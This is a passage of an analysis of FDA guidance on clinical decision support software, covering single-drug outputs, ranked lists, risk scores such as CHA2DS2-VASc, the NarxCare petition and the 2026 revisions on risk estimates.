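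The difference from example 29 seems to be the content of the advice rather than the number of drugs on the screen, and that is a sensible distinction. The oncologist can check "This patient fits the approved use of drug A" against the drug's label in a few minutes. "Give this patient drug A" also implies that drug A is better than the alternatives, which is much harder to check.

If a patient fits the labels of five drugs and the program mentions only one, a hurried oncologist could easily take the message as a recommendation. A program might mention only one if a drug company paid for software that checks just its own product. The guidance doesn't address part of this problem, because it doesn't cover the labelling requirements for decision support distributed by or on behalf of a drug's sponsor. A developer could reduce the risk by checking every approved drug for the cancer, but the program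 would then produce a list of drugs.

The example also covers only uses on the approved label, but oncologists sometimes prescribe drugs off label. At the 2022 webinar, Sean Amato asked about an algorithm that uses the result of a companion diagnostic to match patients to a therapy, on or off label. Brendan O'Leary said the question raised "interesting challenges" and invited him to discuss the product with the FDA. The new example is fairly clear about on-label matches but doesn't address software that names one drug for an off-label use.

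### Why a list isn't enough

A developer who offers a list still has to meet Criterion 4. The FDA illustrates this with the program that ranks chemotherapy drugs and a very similar one for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies, use the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and rank approved treatments by reported outcomes. Neither is for urgent decisions, and both show the clinician which information they took from the record. The FDA classifies the cancer program as non-device CDS but the depression program as a device.

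The two programs differ in what else they show the clinician. The cancer program explains how the developer selected the studies, provides the full reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers randomised them. It also gives the reasons for the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from each drug's label. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

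Together with example 29, these programs show how the two criteria interact:

| | The clinician can review the basis | The clinician can't review the basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Not a device (chemotherapy list) | Device (depression list) |
| One drug | Device under Criterion 3, with enforcement discretion since 2026 if only one option is appropriate | Device, with no enforcement discretion |

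The FDA kept both ranked lists in 2026, and the depression program is now example 32. Its maker could take the program out of device law by adding the missing information, without changing the ranking. Some of that information would probably have little effect. If the program relied on 12 trials, a psychiatrist with a 20-minute appointment wouldn't read 12 full reports. The FDA partly recognises this problem in the 2026 guidance, which now advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant details first.

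The best-matching studies and the warnings could matter more. Suppose the program's first choice for a 78-year-old man with heart disease is a drug that did well in trials of healthy adults in their thirties. The ranking alone gives the psychiatrist no reason to doubt that choice. If she can see the ages of the people in the best-matching trial, and a warning that the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, she has two reasons to consider the second drug on the list.

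## Risk scores and predictions

Some decision support software estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease or suffer some event but doesn't name a treatment, and the clinician decides what to do. In a note under Criterion 3 (support and recommendations) of its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated such estimates like a recommendation for a single drug. It considered both a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" and a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease to be specific outputs.

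### From directives to estimates

The FDA gave no separate reason for the note. McDermott's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) links it to automation bias and suggests the agency sees scores as more diagnostic and directive than a list of options. That is probably right, since the note comes soon after the passage on automation bias. But the argument about drugs doesn't apply easily to probabilities.

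The worry about single answers was that a clinician might accept one drug without considering the others. A probability has no such alternatives. If a program estimates a 12% risk of stroke within five years, the developer can't make it safer by also offering 7% and 19% as options. The program could show how uncertain the estimate is by giving a range from 7% to 19%, but that range would still be a risk probability.

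"Following incorrect advice" is also hard to define for a risk score. If the software gives a patient a 12% risk of stroke and she never has one, the score wasn't necessarily wrong, because a 12% risk means that 88 of every 100 similar patients won't have a stroke. It would be wrong if 25 of every 100 similar patients had strokes, but a clinician can't learn that from one patient. The clinician needs the developer's validation results, which the FDA already asks for under Criterion 4 (independent review).

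People can still rely too much on a number. The pathologists in the countdown experiment estimated percentages and shifted their estimates towards the program's figures. This gives the FDA's note some support, although the pathologists were judging something visible in an image rather than predicting a future event.

A probability becomes advice when someone sets a threshold for acting on it. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose risk is 10% or more. A program that shows only "treat" or "don't treat" gives the same advice for patients at 11% and 60%, and opposite advice for patients at 9% and 11%. A clinician who sees the numbers can tell that the 9% patient is a borderline case and look for anything the program left out. The 2022 guidance classed both the probability and the "treat" or "don't treat" display as specific outputs.

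The rule could give developers a reason to hide a risk estimate. The FDA permits software that uses a woman's family history, earlier mammograms and BRCA1 status (some mutations in this gene greatly raise the risk of breast cancer) to recommend that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an extra ultrasound. The software presumably has some way of recognising high risk. If it also displayed her risk as 40%, the 2022 guidance would have made it a device, even though the number would help the clinician judge whether the extra screening was worthwhile.

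### A stroke score

CHA2DS2-VASc is a score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74. An age of 75 or more counts for two points, as does an earlier stroke. A woman of 72 with hypertension and diabetes scores 4:

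| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Total | 4 |

Her physician can check this in seconds. But it is a risk score for a specific condition, so the 2022 wording covers it.

The meaning of the 4 is harder to check. Published estimates of the yearly stroke risk without treatment are often around 4% or 5% for this score, but they vary between populations. Suppose her risk is 4.5%, and an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) would reduce it by two-thirds. Treating 100 women like her for a year would then prevent three strokes. If the drug also caused one serious bleed, most of them would probably accept the treatment. If she had a bleeding ulcer last month, and treating 100 women with that history would cause four serious bleeds, the choice would be much less clear. Her score would be 4 in both cases, so it doesn't settle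 the decision.

In practice, the decision may be less open than this. American guidelines generally recommend an anticoagulant for women who score 3 or more and men who score 2 or more, so a cardiologist may read "4" as "prescribe". This gives the FDA's note some support, because a score with a well-known threshold can work as advice even if the software names no drug. But she would apply the same threshold if she added up the points on paper, so any over-reliance would be on the guideline, not the software.

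Physicians can misread a score if the software doesn't show which version it uses. In 2024, European cardiologists adopted a version without the point for sex and recommended treatment at 2 points or more. An otherwise healthy woman of 66 with atrial fibrillation scores 2 on the older version and 1 on the newer one. Neither version's guideline firmly recommends treatment for her, but a physician who applied the European threshold to her older score would think the European guideline did.

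### Simple calculations

The FDA addresses tools like this in a separate guidance, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, under which it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that performs simple calculations clinicians routinely use. Examples include body mass index and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is. The 2022 guidance on decision support left this policy in force. A basic CHA2DS2-VASc calculator was therefore a device under the 2022 guidance, but there was a strong case that the FDA would not enforce device rules against it.

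The calculation has to be both simple and routine. A model that uses hundreds of items from the record isn't simple, however many hospitals rely on it. A formula that one research group published last month may be simple, but clinicians don't routinely use it yet. If the software also names a drug and a dose, it does more than calculate a score, and the developer would need another basis for regulatory relief.

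The case is less clear when the software fills in the score from the patient's record. The arithmetic stays the same, but the software now has to find the diagnoses. Suppose a man of 60 had a stroke at another hospital, and the only evidence of it is in a scanned letter. The software gives him 0 points instead of 2, which would be enough for guidelines to recommend an anticoagulant. A physician who trusts the 0 and doesn't prescribe one might have avoided this mistake with a manual calculator, which would have required her to enter whether he had had a stroke. Entering the items by hand is slower, but it makes the clinician review most of the basis for the score.

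The relief may also change. The FDA lists a draft revision of the policy among the guidance planned for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *CDRH’s FY 2027 Proposed Guidances* (2026). The post adds that companies often rely on the current version and that a revision could significantly affect industry, depending on what the agency changes.

### Possible opioid addiction

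Example 4 in the 2022 guidance is software that uses patients' medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data to identify those with a "possible diagnosis" of opioid addiction. The FDA objected only under its rule about single answers, because the software gives a specific output.

That rule makes more sense here than for a stroke score. Suppose a patient has collected opioid prescriptions from three physicians in two months. She may be addicted, but her pain may also be poorly treated, or she may have moved and had trouble finding a new doctor. A program that mentions only addiction could lead a hurried physician to stop looking for other explanations, so a list of all three would be a useful reminder.

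The FDA dropped this example in 2026 without explaining why. The software probably wouldn't qualify for enforcement discretion, because the same prescriptions can have several explanations. The geographical data could be another obstacle, since the FDA now reads Criterion 2 as requiring accepted sources to support the information's relevance to patient care. Postcodes may help to predict addiction across a whole state, but a physician may learn very little about a patient from hers.

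### The NarxCare petition

NarxCare, a similar product from Bamboo Health, was already in wide use. It analyses state records of prescriptions for controlled drugs and gives each patient separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, plus a composite score for the risk of a fatal overdose. According to *Clinicians’ Perspective on NarxCare* (Buonora, 2023), clinicians in more than 45 states see the scores displayed prominently in the medical record, for example next to the patient's height, weight and allergies. National pharmacies such as Walmart's also display them.

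The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit group, petitioned the FDA in late April 2023 to treat NarxCare as a misbranded medical device, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*. The group argued that NarxCare's scores were keeping patients from medicines they needed. It asked for a warning letter, a mandatory recall and a notice telling clinicians not to use the scores, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist and senior fellow at the group, told Anson that physicians need enough information about a score to override it, and that he could find no public account of what went into NarxCare's scores.

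Webster's complaint is about Criterion 4 and is a stronger objection than the one about single outputs. A physician can recalculate a CHA2DS2-VASc score and dispute the result, but she can't do that with a proprietary score whose formula she has never seen.

Bamboo Health said that NarxCare was "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers to decide, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist who has evaluated prescription monitoring programs, told Axios that the company was "splitting hairs". Bamboo thought a score was too weak to count as a recommendation, while the FDA, in its 2022 note, treated a score as too directive. Bamboo didn't need to show that NarxCare made recommendations, because the statute also exempts software that merely supports a professional.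 But to use the exemption for decision support, it would still have had to let clinicians review the basis for the scores.

The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July without settling the question. Anson reports that it did so because the request was "not within the scope" of the petition process. The agency explained this reason more fully when it turned down an unrelated petition about children's doses of acetaminophen. Citeline's *US FDA’s Petition Procedures No Place For OTC Acetaminophen Pediatric Dosing Enforcement* quotes it as saying that requests for enforcement actions fall outside its procedures for citizen petitions. The rejection of the NarxCare petition therefore doesn't mean that the FDA agreed with Bamboo. The attorney Ben Zegarelli told Axios that a decision that NarxCare was a device could also have brought the agency into conflict with some state laws.

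There is little evidence on how clinicians use the scores. Buonora found their exact use unclear, and Axios reported that nobody knew how much providers relied on them. Researchers could measure this reliance by giving physicians the same patient histories with randomly assigned scores and comparing what they prescribe.

Anson describes a 2021 study of nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana, which concluded that the scores were a useful initial screening tool and 86.5% accurate in identifying patients at low risk of opioid misuse. A false alarm would harm a low-risk patient, though, and false alarms could still be common at that accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 patients are at low risk, and the figure means the program correctly clears 86.5% of them, about 122 low-risk patients would get a higher score than they should. That is more than the 100 patients whose risk is actually higher.

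If researchers found that high scores led to fewer prescriptions, the cause might be fear of prosecution rather than automation bias. The Center for U.S. Policy told Axios that providers fear prosecution by the Drug Enforcement Administration if they prescribe to someone with a high score. A physician with that fear may refuse the drug even if she thinks the score is wrong. A better explanation of the score wouldn't help her much, because she is worried about how an investigator will read it. If she prescribes the drug, a pharmacy can still refuse to dispense it, or an insurer can refuse to pay for it. The FDA's criteria cover whether a professional can review a recommendation, but not whether an insurer can act on the same score.

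### Risk estimates since January 2026

The FDA removed its note on risk scores in the 2026 guidance, but its new examples suggest that estimates still do not pass Criterion 3. One example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. Faruq and Deoras list it as meeting every criterion except Criterion 3. It is therefore still a device, though one under enforcement discretion.

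The agency contrasts the permitted predictions with more urgent ones:

| What the software predicts | Criteria the FDA says it fails | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events | 3 | Enforcement discretion |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | 4 | Oversight |
| Death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | 3 | Enforcement discretion |
| Death during the operation or hospital stay, to guide immediate escalation of care | 4 | Oversight |
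| Admission to hospital for heart failure | 3 and 4 | Oversight |

Enforcement discretion requires that only one option be clinically appropriate. This condition fits predictions poorly, because a patient's risk is not an option that someone chooses. Perhaps the FDA means that a patient has only one risk of a given event for the software to report. Almost any risk score would then qualify if it met the other three criteria. A stricter reading is possible, since two credible models may give the same patient risks of 8% and 12%. But two of the agency's seven examples are risk estimates, so it probably intends the first reading.

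The two cardiovascular programs use the same information and differ only in how far ahead they predict. The transplant programs differ in more ways. The permitted one uses the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to help patients and clinicians plan before the operation. The other uses "near real-time physiologic measurements", which look very much like the signals that Criterion 1 excludes, although Faruq and Deoras cite only Criterion 4 against it. If the measurements are such signals, the program would remain a device even if clinicians had plenty of time.

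### Time until the event and time to decide

The time until a predicted event is only a rough guide to how long the clinician has to decide. A transplant team may discuss a patient's one-year risk weeks before the operation, as the FDA expects. But when a donor lung becomes available, the team may have an hour or less to accept it, and a surgeon might look at the same estimate then. This urgent use probably wouldn't count against a developer that intends the software only for planning, since the criteria depend on intended use.

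The heart-failure program (example 24 in 2022, now example 23) may have the opposite problem. The software analyses information such as daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, possibly from a wearable product, to predict an admission for heart failure. The FDA calls this time-critical without saying how far ahead the software predicts. That description seems right if the admission is expected within 24 hours. But if the prediction covers the next 30 days, a nurse could phone the patient that afternoon, ask about swelling and missed tablets, and arrange for a physician to review the dose the next day. That leaves time to examine the basis of the prediction, and a developer could reasonably argue that the program resembles the permitted cardiovascular one.

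The FDA treats a similar program for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, less strictly. That software uses the patient's age and average number of steps per day to list follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. The agency says that the use isn't time-critical and that the program is non-device CDS if it properly explains the basis for its suggestions. Both programs use daily measurements to follow a chronic illness. The FDA may think heart failure gets worse faster, which is plausible for some patients, but it didn't say so.

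The developer of the heart-failure program could copy this design and list next steps instead of a risk. That would satisfy Criterion 3, but the program might still fail Criterion 4, because the FDA could consider the decision urgent.

Predicting an admission also differs from predicting a stroke because clinicians help decide whether an admission happens. As with sepsis alarms, over-reliance can make the program look more accurate, because a physician who trusts it too much may admit a patient who could have stayed at home. Another physician may respond to the same warning by adjusting the patient's medicines and so prevent the admission, which a simple comparison of predictions with admissions would count as a false alarm.
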